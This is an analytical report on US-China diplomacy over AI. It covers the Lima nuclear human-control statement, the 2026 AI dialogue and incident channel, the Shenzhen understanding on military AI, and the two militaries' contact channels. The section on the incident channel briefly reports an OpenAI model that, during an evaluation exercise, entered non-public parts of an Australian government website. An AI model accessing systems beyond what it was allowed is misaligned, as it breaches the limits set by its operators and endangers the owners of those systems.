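Biden's officials had been trying to get other countries to accept human control over nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States adopted a policy of requiring human involvement, or a "human in the loop", in every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. It made a similar commitment jointly with Britain and France.

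In February 2023 the United States included the same idea in a draft political declaration on military AI that it wanted many countries to endorse. By November it had removed the provision. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, said many governments had welcomed it but others wanted much more discussion, and she did not want it to become a "stumbling block".

China had several reasons to hesitate. Lawfare suggests one was reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of an offer because an adversary makes it. The United States was also offering nothing new, since it already had the policy. Sullivan adds that Russia had opposed similar wording in multilateral bodies, so accepting it from the United States would have put some distance between China and its closest major partner.

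Just before the Geneva talks, Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024) reported that the United States was still urging China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. In Keaten's *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (2024), Paul Scharre, an AI expert at CNAS, called strict human control over nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear". But that autumn, China declined to endorse a text with a similar provision at an international summit in Seoul.

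Xi accepted the sentence in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months after Seoul. Sullivan says the agreement took more than a year to negotiate. When a reporter asked what had changed, he would not explain China's thinking and replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

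The sentence's wording and placement may have made it easier for China to accept. The American, British and French commitment covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" a nuclear decision, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision. The United States and China also put the sentence in the part of their readouts about AI, so China could accept it without reopening the nuclear talks it had suspended in July. This is an inference, as neither government has confirmed that the wording or placement mattered.

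It is also uncertain how much the Geneva dialogue contributed to the Lima statement. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the dialogue with producing it. Some connection is plausible, since both delegations in Geneva expressed fear of a war triggered by computers. But Sullivan and Wang had been left to handle the nuclear question since Woodside, six months before Geneva, and some participants in track-two talks also claim some credit.

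### What the Lima sentence covers

The two governments described the presidents' position on human control of nuclear weapons in almost the same words. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the presidents "affirmed" the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in the English version of the Chinese readout, which appears in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, they "stressed" it.

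The nuclear sentence stands out because it is the only statement on military AI from Lima that appears in both texts. The White House also reported that the presidents wanted to address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety, and develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". China's English text omits these points and includes only less contentious ones, such as international cooperation and AI for good.

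Its wording is narrow:

- **"Affirmed" or "stressed":** Both verbs express a view and stop short of a promise. Sullivan told reporters that the White House would present the sentence as an agreement, but the word "agreed" does not appear in it.
- **"The need":** The presidents described what ought to happen. They did not spell out what either government must do.
- **"Maintain":** The word implies that humans already have control, so neither country has to change anything.
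- **"Human control":** The presidents gave no definition. A leader who questions advisers for twenty minutes has control, but so, on a loose reading, does an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in ten seconds.
- **"The decision":** This leaves out everything that informs the decision beforehand and everything that carries it out afterwards.
- **"To use nuclear weapons":** Raising the alert level or moving launchers is not use. Conventional and cyber attacks also fall outside the sentence, even if their target is the other side's nuclear forces.

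The sentence does not mention AI, and only the surrounding paragraph connects it to AI. Taken literally, the sentence also applies to older and simpler kinds of automation.

A few invented cases show how much room this leaves:

| Case | Is it compatible with the Lima sentence? |
|---|---|
| Software launches a missile and no person makes a decision | No |
| Software reports an attack, and a president orders a launch because of the report | Yes |
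| Software recommends nuclear targets, and a president approves them | Yes |
| A person orders a launch, and an uncrewed submarine finds its own way to the target with the weapon | Yes |
| A leader sets up a machine in advance to launch if the capital is destroyed | Unclear |

The last case is the hardest. The Soviet Union came close to it in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter. Once leaders had switched it on, it could give a small crew in a bunker the authority to launch if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command. If a country built the same system without the crew, the only human decision would be to switch it on, perhaps days before a launch and without knowing what would trigger it. Someone could still defend this as human control, because nothing in the Lima text rules it out.

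Press accounts have sometimes overstated the statement's scope. The Times, for example, describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is one part of command and control.

As with the later statements on human control, the presidents provided no means of checking this one.

### Did the statement change anything?

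The Lima statement arguably required neither government to give anything up. The United States had followed the policy since 2022, and the Biden administration had written an explicit prohibition into a national security memorandum a month earlier, as GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* points out. There is no public sign that Xi wanted to hand the launch decision to a machine, and Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone doing so. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government keeps humans in charge for its own reasons, whatever the other does. They say the two sides negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement.

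But China had never made such a statement before, New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported. It had resisted for a year, which governments do not usually do if they consider a statement meaningless. This suggests that Xi made some political sacrifice, perhaps in relations with Russia or by accepting an American idea, but it does not show that he gave up any military plan.

Sun calls the statement a "clear red line" and a foundation for wider efforts to manage risk. Sullivan defended it similarly in Lima, saying "you need to start somewhere". He was less worried about an imminent handover to machines than about two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on almost anything about nuclear weapons or AI.

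The Lima statement probably did not change how either country runs its nuclear forces. It still has some value as a precedent, because Xi publicly accepted a rule about human control that later negotiators can start from. A Chinese official would also find it awkward to argue for automated launch now.

But nobody built on this precedent for a year and a half. In May 2026, CNAS was still recommending that experts from the two governments meet to work out what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice. Later that year, Asia Society called the understanding reached in Lima the only concrete one on AI between the two countries.

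### The pause after Lima

Biden had two months left in office when he met Xi in Lima. When a reporter asked whether Trump would carry out what the presidents had agreed, Sullivan said the incoming administration had given no assurances. Sullivan says he then urged Trump's team to continue the AI dialogue. He found their approach "far more laissez-faire", and they did not seem particularly interested.

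Sullivan is defending his own record here, but other evidence supports his account. A week after the Geneva talks, RSIS (2024), a research institute in Singapore, warned that a Trump administration might suspend the dialogue altogether. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington told The Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance. He said they saw AI as a winner-take-all race, so their priority was to speed up.

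Asia Society gives a more bureaucratic reason. Diplomats and White House staff had run the Geneva channel, and no agency with both technical knowledge of advanced AI and authority over it was involved. When the administration changed, those staff left and the State Department post that Center had held disappeared. Stronger institutions might have kept some contact going, but they probably could not have held a second Geneva meeting if the new White House did not want one.

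China does not seem to have treated ending the pause as urgent either. Sullivan believes that Xi and Wang were serious about cooperation on AI but expected it to develop slowly. When Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, China raised AI as a general area for cooperation, according to CNAS. The leaders did not discuss it in depth, and no talks followed. This makes the friendly statements that Sun cites from after the meeting less significant.

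AI Safety in China reports that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called in January 2026 for the official dialogue to resume. In February Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI.

American interest returned that spring, after Anthropic revealed Mythos, an AI model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The Times reported that alarm in both capitals led officials to discuss reviving the talks before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. The two governments held their next AI meeting in New York in September 2026, 28 months after the Geneva meeting.

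## What have the two governments agreed since talks resumed in 2026?

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a direct line for reporting AI incidents. Both governments published these commitments in September in almost the same words, and neither commitment mentions weapons or armed forces. Military AI came up at the Shenzhen summit in November, but only Bessent has described what the presidents agreed about it. By early December, neither government seems to have announced that the line was working or that the dialogue had met again.

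### Why the talks resumed

In Geneva, Chinese officials had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as theoretical. Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can break into computers, made at least one danger concrete, because it threatens any country that relies on them. AI Safety in China reports that Bessent described the new talks as "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors (which include criminals and terrorists).

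Some influential Chinese institutions had similar worries. On 13 May, as Trump's visit began, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, published an essay that used Mythos to illustrate how fast AI was advancing and warned that loss of control over AI could cause security problems in several fields, including nuclear weapons. Just before the summit, the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, listed AI safety among the challenges that the two countries share. AI safety was easier to agree on than weapons, since neither government gains when criminals get a hacking tool.

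Bessent and He were already meeting to preserve the tariff truce, which explains the form of the talks better than it explains why they covered AI. But the trade war also helped, because the truce gave both governments a reason not to walk out over AI.

The presidents' own interest also mattered, mostly because it created deadlines. Officials need something to announce at each summit, and a dialogue requires little of either side. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the relationship between Trump and Xi now defines relations between their countries, and that the two countries' leaders had never met so often in a single year.

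Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference on 17 July. The conference may have added some urgency over the summer, but it cannot explain the original decision to hold talks, because the two presidents had agreed to them two months earlier.

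### Beijing, May

At the May summit, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI but did not agree on what the talks would cover. China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would establish a dialogue between the governments, but did not give its scope. Bessent ranked the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the visit, alongside trade and investment. The title of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May presented the summit as a success for American workers, farmers and industry.

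Bessent's focus on non-state actors was fairly narrow. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested a broader approach, calling for a "race to the top" on safety and saying the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". Neither man mentioned military AI in these remarks. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion of the summit among specialists published at Stanford University, described the new channels as holding only "uncertain promise".

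Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, a timetable that China did not confirm, but they took about 18 weeks to begin. On 21 July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials would meet before Xi's visit to Washington but had not yet set the dates. By then the expected agenda had grown to include the risks of frontier models (the most capable AI systems) and tensions over the competition to build them.

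### New York, 20 September

Bessent and He met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters for the eighth round of the trade consultations, which now included AI. Afterwards Bessent told reporters that the talks had been successful and focused on trade and AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Berkowitz writes that Bessent focused on the incident channel in these meetings.

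The Chinese account four days later covered AI in much less detail than trade. Global Times quotes the commerce ministry's spokesman on tariff reductions, new councils for trade and investment, and an extension of the truce. He said the two sides had reached "multiple points of consensus". His only sentence on the AI talks mentioned no result.

This probably means that China was saving the news for the presidents, since its foreign ministry announced the incident channel only two days after the spokesman's briefing. It is less likely that the officials had settled nothing on AI.

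### Washington, 23–25 September

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Xi's state visit came out late on the evening of 25 September. The Chinese version, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), followed the next day. It puts AI seventh of eight items, just ahead of two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both governments, and they match almost sentence for sentence:

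| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
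| Incident channel | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| Human control | Not in the AI passage | Not in the list of eight items |

Officials almost certainly negotiated this text together, which makes it the firmest result of the year, but it is modest. Agreeing to "exchange views" doesn't commit either government to negotiate anything, and both passages give benefits the same weight as risks. The phrase "next exchange" suggests that both governments counted the New York meeting as the first.

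The difference in dates is small. "By November" would have allowed a meeting in October, but under either version officials should have met before December.

According to Berkowitz and CBS News, the White House announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The dialogue probably has the same scope under both names. However, researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An American official who took the word literally could conclude that a faulty autopilot on a drone boat is not an "SI incident", while a Chinese official could hardly deny that it is an AI incident.

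In Washington, human control came up only in Xi's remarks. He said that AI must develop under it, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The Straits Times reported that Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. China's list also omits the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, which would have been the easiest statement on military AI to reaffirm.

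CBS News concluded that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). That wording emphasizes developing the technology, whereas Bessent has mostly talked about its dangers.

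### What the incident channel leaves open

The published agreement on the channel is a single sentence. Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but the governments have not explained what would make either of them use it.

The two governments have not defined an incident. The American proposal in New York concerned AI-related incidents that affect national security, but the September texts dropped that qualification. In November, Bessent spoke of each government swiftly telling the other about a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A real case could meet one of these three standards but not another.

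EconoTimes also describes an incident from June 2026 in which an OpenAI model, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone's medical records had been accessed. If the website had been Chinese, the American government might have had to call Beijing, or it might have decided that a harmless intrusion by a company's model was not serious enough to require a call. If Chinese technicians had found the intrusion first, they would have had to guess whether an American spy agency was behind it.

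The case is harder if criminals attack an American bank using a Chinese model that anyone can download. It is unclear whether China would have to report the attack as an incident involving its own model, or whether it would know about it. Bessent has complained about "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, so the question could come up soon.

Neither government has named an office to answer alerts sent through the channel. The Treasury is a plausible choice on the American side because Bessent pushed for the channel. But an official in an economic ministry who received an alert about a military network would first have to find someone with the authority to discuss it.

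Bessent wants alerts to be swift, but the governments have announced no time limit and no promise to staff the line around the clock. Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington in winter, so an official in Washington who discovers a problem at 3 p.m. would be calling Beijing at 4 a.m. local time. The governments also have not said what should happen after the call, such as whether the side that caused the incident must explain it or help to stop it.

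In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that one side could still mistake a technical fault for an attack unless both share criteria for giving notice and an understanding of how to respond. Xiao Qian, of the Tsinghua centre where Sun works, gave the same warning in May and called for ways to communicate about AI incidents. It is encouraging that experts in both countries see this gap, though the channel has yet to close it.

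The text leaves open whether the channel covers military incidents, which is the most important question here. China, at least, may expect to handle military emergencies elsewhere, since its release lists the planned military memorandum separately. But "AI incidents" is broad enough to include a drone that opens fire by mistake, and neither government has ruled that out. If a military cyber unit lost control of an AI agent, the incident could fall under either arrangement. In a crisis, officials might lose time deciding which one to use.

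### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to compare ways of keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". That sounded like an exchange of practices, but after the summit he described a rule.

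On 20 November Bessent gave CNBC three versions of it, all quoted in a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and added in the same sentence that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said that no "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The story also mentions "other safeguards" but does not list any.

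A few invented cases show how far apart the three versions are. In each one, nobody approves the machine's individual choices:

| Case | Humans involved in any decision | No autonomy for major actions | A human involved in launching a major operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software orders more ammunition for a base | Breaks the rule | Allowed | Allowed |
| A Phalanx gun on automatic shoots down a missile | Breaks the rule, unless switching the gun on counts as involvement | Probably allowed | Allowed |
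| A drone finds and destroys a single truck | Breaks the rule, unless launching the drone counts as involvement | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Software selects and strikes hundreds of targets in a war that a president has ordered | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule | Allowed |
| Software starts a war by attacking a naval base | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule |

The first version covers nearly all military uses of AI. Taken literally, it would forbid some that neither country is likely to give up, such as automatic missile defence. The last version forbids almost nothing that either country is known to want, because a president could meet its condition by ordering a campaign and then let software run the rest of the war.

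The middle version would be the most useful limit if the governments could agree on what "major" means. A strike on one patrol boat would be a small action during a war, but it could start one between the United States and China. This ambiguity is a serious weakness because the accidents most likely to start a crisis are small. "Involved" is also as vague as "human control" was in the Lima sentence.

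Bessent probably did not intend three different rules. He was speaking on television, and in the last version he was defending the agreement against the charge that rivalry would undo it. The narrower wording is probably closer to what the presidents discussed, because both militaries could accept it far more easily. But nobody has published the exact wording that a rule for weapons needs.

The Chinese readout confirms none of the versions. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He was describing what both countries ought to do. The readout records agreements explicitly, as in "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for a relationship of strategic stability. It also reports Trump's remarks on Taiwan and on relations in general, but nothing he said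 about AI.

No White House document on the meeting seems to have confirmed Bessent's wording either. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. This is weak support, because BigGo is a financial news aggregator and "minimum guardrails" has no obvious military meaning. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), published nine days after the summit, notes in its headline that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

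The gap has two plausible explanations. Xi may have accepted a rule on military decisions in private while his officials kept to general wording in public. Something similar may have happened in Lima with the line on "prudent and responsible" military AI, which only the White House published. Or Bessent may have made a friendly exchange about human control sound firmer than Xi meant it. Xi's public remark fits both explanations, because it is broad enough to include military decisions but commits him to nothing specific about them.

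The Shenzhen understanding covers much more than the Lima statement, because even its narrowest version would apply to conventional war. But it is a weaker record of what China has accepted. The Lima statement appears in both governments' readouts, so an American negotiator can hold a Chinese counterpart to it. The only source the negotiator could cite for the Shenzhen understanding is an interview with the American Treasury secretary.

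### The November exchange and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the dialogue, according to *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes reported that neither government had announced a date. There seems to be no public report since then of a separate meeting.

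The silence on AI is more significant because the same officials publicised their trade work. On 19 November, Ng reports, China's commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade, a joint body that deals with tariffs, had held its first meeting by video six days earlier. The two governments could easily have announced a similar meeting on AI, since both had promised one.

The governments may be counting the Shenzhen summit itself as the exchange. Bessent had said that it would advance the dialogue, and AI did come up there. But the presidents met for about an hour and also discussed trade, Taiwan and other matters, so they could not have covered the work Bessent had planned on testing models before release. If officials held no other session, the dialogue has not met its first deadline in any useful sense.

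The incident channel seems to be no further along. In November, Bessent said that the two sides had agreed to establish it, as they had announced in September. Neither government has publicly reported a test call or a first alert. They could be setting it up, or already have it working, without saying so, but there is no public evidence yet that anyone could use it.

Neither government has announced an AI agenda for the presidents' meeting in Miami in mid-December. The two sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan, which might include AI, but the Chinese readout does not describe the plan's contents.

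Trade will probably come first. The tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the two presidents still have to settle planned tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods from each country. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy so they could show results. Bessent said he was approaching Miami with "a very realistic point of view".

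## Do the two armed forces discuss AI with each other?

No public record shows the American and Chinese armed forces discussing AI with each other. They have six main channels, from calls between ministers to regular meetings on safety at sea, and used most of them in 2026, but published accounts of those contacts mention neither AI nor uncrewed craft. This is a serious gap because any working arrangement for a stray drone or a faulty targeting system would have to involve officers, and economic officials lead the AI dialogue.

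### The six channels

| Channel | Who takes part | Purpose | Latest known contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers | The US secretary of war and the Chinese defence minister | Political direction, and contact in a crisis | Beijing, May 2026 |
| Theatre commanders | The head of US Indo-Pacific Command and the PLA's regional commanders | Operations in the western Pacific | Delegations met in Victoria, Canada, in late summer 2026 |
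| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | A US deputy assistant secretary and a PLA major general | Review of the whole military relationship | Washington, 15–16 December 2025 |
| Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group | A Pentagon director and a PLA senior colonel | Ways to reach each other in a crisis | Washington, 2–3 November 2026 |
| MMCA | Officers who run naval and air operations | Safety at sea and in the air | Shanghai, 18–20 November 2026 |
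| Defense Telephone Link | Ministers and senior officers | Urgent or scheduled calls | Unclear |

The ministers' channel is the most senior, but the two ministers are not quite equals. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth runs a department that directs American forces. His counterpart, Admiral Dong Jun, mostly handles military diplomacy, while the Central Military Commission gives the PLA its orders. Hegseth accompanied Trump to Beijing in May 2026, the first time a defence secretary had travelled to China with a president. He talked with Dong at the state banquet but apparently had no separate meeting with him, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China*, which suggests this was because the United States has long avoided implying that the Chinese minister is the right counterpart. China's defence ministry gave the contact more weight, saying that the two men had exchanged views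 on military ties (Jiang, 2026, *Chinese, US defense chiefs discuss military ties during Trump visit*). Two weeks later Hegseth attended the Shangri-La Dialogue, a yearly defence conference in Singapore, but a major general led the PLA's delegation there (China Daily, 2026).

The theatre commanders would be closest to a crisis. The PLA divides its forces among regional theatre commands, and the Eastern one would lead a war over Taiwan. After Woodside, the two governments agreed that these commanders would hold calls with the head of US Indo-Pacific Command. Teng and Abbugao (2024) list these calls among the restored talks, and the first took place in September 2024. In 2026 the Eastern commander, General Yang Zhibin, took a delegation to a conference of defence chiefs in Canada that Indo-Pacific Command co-hosted. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026)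 mentions a bilateral meeting there with American representatives but does not make clear whether Yang met the American commander.

The policy talks take place about once a year between officials who prepare decisions for others to make. At the nineteenth round, in December 2025, Deputy Assistant Secretary Alvaro Smith told Major General Ye Jiang that the United States wanted "a wider range" of military communications, according to the Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025). No round seems to have taken place yet in 2026.

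The crisis working group is the most obviously relevant to AI accidents because it deals with how the two militaries reach each other when something has gone wrong. Cynthia Carras of the Pentagon and Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the November meeting. They discussed more channels for managing a crisis and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Pentagon says the group meets annually, but it first met in October 2020 and this was only its fourth meeting.

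The Defense Telephone Link, a hotline between the Pentagon and the defence ministry in Beijing, has operated since 2008. Staff have arranged most of its calls in advance. *From Pandemic to Purges* (2026), a study of Chinese military diplomacy, records a secure video call between Hegseth and Dong in September 2025, but it is unclear whether they used this link.

### Why AI is missing from the readouts

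A short readout is weak evidence about what people discussed. The official accounts of the Geneva talks left out the fear of a computer-triggered nuclear war, which both delegations had raised. Some military readouts contain almost no information. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) described the MMCA meeting of May 2026 as "discussions between operators" on reducing unsafe encounters. An identical sentence appears in U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army* (2025), which covers a meeting six months earlier. If staff copy text from one readout to the next, it would probably not mention a new topic.

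At the November 2025 MMCA session, the officers went through typical cases of encounters at sea and in the air, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). Drones may well have come up, since both countries fly and sail uncrewed craft in the region. That would still be a conversation about one encounter, not about how either military uses AI.

It is less likely that the two militaries have a regular, undisclosed agenda item on AI. Both governments publicized their AI agreements in September and could easily have added a military contribution. That month, Godek and Elmgren were still recommending that the two countries adapt their military channels to cover AI.

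Timing is part of the explanation. The MMCA officers discuss each year's topics at their session the previous autumn, so the 2026 agenda dates from November 2025, before the two governments had agreed to an AI dialogue. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the second day of the officers' three-day meeting in Shanghai, and Bessent described the understanding on human involvement only on the third, so the officers could hardly have worked on it there. They agreed on topics for 2027, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026), but the Chinese navy has not said what they are. If AI is not among them, the MMCA may not take it up before 2028 unless someone senior intervenes.

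A 1999 US statute also limits what American officers can discuss. It bars the Pentagon from contacts that would create a security risk by exposing the PLA to advanced capabilities, including surveillance and joint combat operations. Officers could probably still discuss how to report a drone accident, but they would have much more trouble explaining how the drone's software controls its actions, which is what the PLA would most like to know.

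### How the rules for encounters work

The MMCA commits the two militaries to meet and talk about safety, but it does not set rules for how ships manoeuvre. The two sides hold two working group meetings a year and an annual session, which usually coincides with the second working group meeting. China's defence ministry describes the purpose as contact between front-line forces to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to Xinhua's *China says Hawaii meetings add positivity to military relations with US* (2025).

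The instructions for captains and pilots are in a separate memorandum, the Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters. The two defence ministries signed it in November 2014 with a section on ships and added one on aircraft in September 2015. The memorandum is voluntary, and much of it repeats older international rules on avoiding collisions.

Suppose an American destroyer and a Chinese frigate meet in the South China Sea. Each keeps a lookout and identifies the other. They radio each other their intentions and keep a safe distance. Neither points guns, missiles or fire-control radar at the other, because a crew that detects a targeting radar may think an attack is seconds away. Pilots follow similar rules, which also ask them to avoid rude language and unfriendly gestures. If one side thinks the other behaved dangerously, its officers can raise the case at the next MMCA meeting.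 That meeting may be months away, so the process is better at correcting habits than at stopping a crisis.

The rules work through people, who have to be able to see, answer and take responsibility:

| What the rules assume | Where an uncrewed craft may not fit |
|---|---|
| Someone keeps watch and understands the scene | Software may misread an unusual boat, or an operator ashore may see a delayed picture |
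| Someone answers the radio | The call may reach nobody if the craft has no voice link or the other side is jamming it |
| People aboard have a reason to be careful | Nobody on the craft can be hurt, so its owner may accept more risk, and an opponent may feel freer to ram or seize it |
| A commander answers for what happened | Responsibility may lie with the operator, the officer who sent the craft out, or the people who wrote its software |

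The law rests on a similar assumption. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship must have, among other things, a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. Lawyers disagree about whether a vessel with nobody aboard can meet that definition, so the two navies could argue over whether a drone boat has a warship's rights before they discussed its behaviour.

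In December 2016, a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater drone from the water off the Philippines as the American survey ship that had launched it was trying to recover it. The survey ship's crew demanded the drone back by radio, but the Chinese ship left with it. China said it had removed an unidentified object to protect shipping, while the Pentagon said the drone was American property with sovereign immunity. China returned it five days later.

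That was a fairly easy case because the drone was unarmed, and American sailors saw who took it and could complain at once. An incident involving an armed craft operating alone, hundreds of miles from its operators, might leave both governments unsure what had happened.

A pilot flying a drone by remote control can keep it at a safe distance and may be able to answer a call, but the rules fit much less well when a craft makes its own decisions and has lost contact with its base. The two militaries have not published a shared interpretation of how the rules apply in that case, and new rules for uncrewed craft have been proposed but not adopted.

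### Contacts that stop in a crisis

The MMCA's first big test came in April 2001, three years after it began, when an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan with 24 people aboard, whom China held for 11 days. American officials telephoned their Chinese counterparts for hours and got no answer. According to the South China Morning Post, the collision showed the agreement's limits. The two militaries had agreed to hold meetings about safety, but the agreement did not require Chinese officials to answer calls.

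China cancelled the theatre commanders' talks, the policy talks and the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The Chinese military was holding large exercises around Taiwan at the time, so the channels closed when an accident was more likely.

In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington called it a spy balloon, and Beijing said it was a weather balloon that had blown off course. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin soon asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but the Chinese ministry refused, saying the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The incident is the closest real precedent for an accident with an autonomous craft, because the balloon had no crew and, by China's account,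 had strayed.

The two sides restored high-level contacts after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. The policy talks and the MMCA talks resumed over the following months, and the ministers met in Singapore in May 2024. In November 2024, Dong declined to meet Austin, the first such breakdown in a year (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). China blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. But that same month, officers from both countries held MMCA talks in the Chinese port of Qingdao, which the American side described as a way to "clarify intent" (Sim, *China, US militaries hold fresh talks to manage risks*).

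The MMCA also met in April 2025, at the height of the tariff war. This was the first working-level military meeting of Trump's second term, according to Baird Maritime's *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese Navy says*. The technical meetings can therefore continue through a trade war and a snub between ministers, though they stopped after Pelosi's visit. Both the 2022 and 2024 disputes were over Taiwan, where a military AI accident would probably do the most damage.

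### Reward or insurance

The two governments disagree about the purpose of military contact. Washington mostly treats it as a safeguard against misunderstanding. In *DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy*, Smith told his Chinese hosts in July 2026 that the Pentagon wanted communication to endure "regardless of broader strategic dynamics". On this view, contact is most valuable when relations are worst, because a mistake is then most likely to look like an attack. American officers also see a precedent in the agreement on incidents at sea that the American and Soviet navies signed in 1972 and kept going after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

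Beijing is more inclined to treat contact as dependent on good relations. At the same embassy event, Ambassador Xie Feng welcomed the improvement but named four "red lines" that Washington should not challenge: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and its right to development. Robson (2026) reported both men's remarks. In November, the defence ministry spokesman Chen Xi said China values strategic communication with the US military. He also hoped Washington would follow through on what the presidents had agreed and "properly manage differences", according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). The wording is polite, but it makes the military relationship depend partly on how the United States acts in other areas.

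Geography explains much of China's reluctance to hold military talks. American ships and aircraft regularly patrol near China's coast, while Chinese forces rarely operate near America's, so better safety rules make it less risky for the United States to run patrols that China wants to stop. Chinese analysts sometimes compare this to giving a seat belt to a speeding driver. Some uncertainty about how the PLA will react may also make American commanders more cautious, which suits Beijing. China can also show anger by cancelling a meeting, without moving any ships.

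The American position has a weakness too, because Washington has also used military contact as a reward. In 2018 it withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise because of Chinese military outposts in the South China Sea. Paul Buchanan, a security analyst whom Robson quotes, describes better military cooperation as an "olive branch" that the United States can offer after its pressure on trade. But a joint exercise is more of a favour than an emergency phone line is, because closing the line leaves both sides worse off if something goes wrong.

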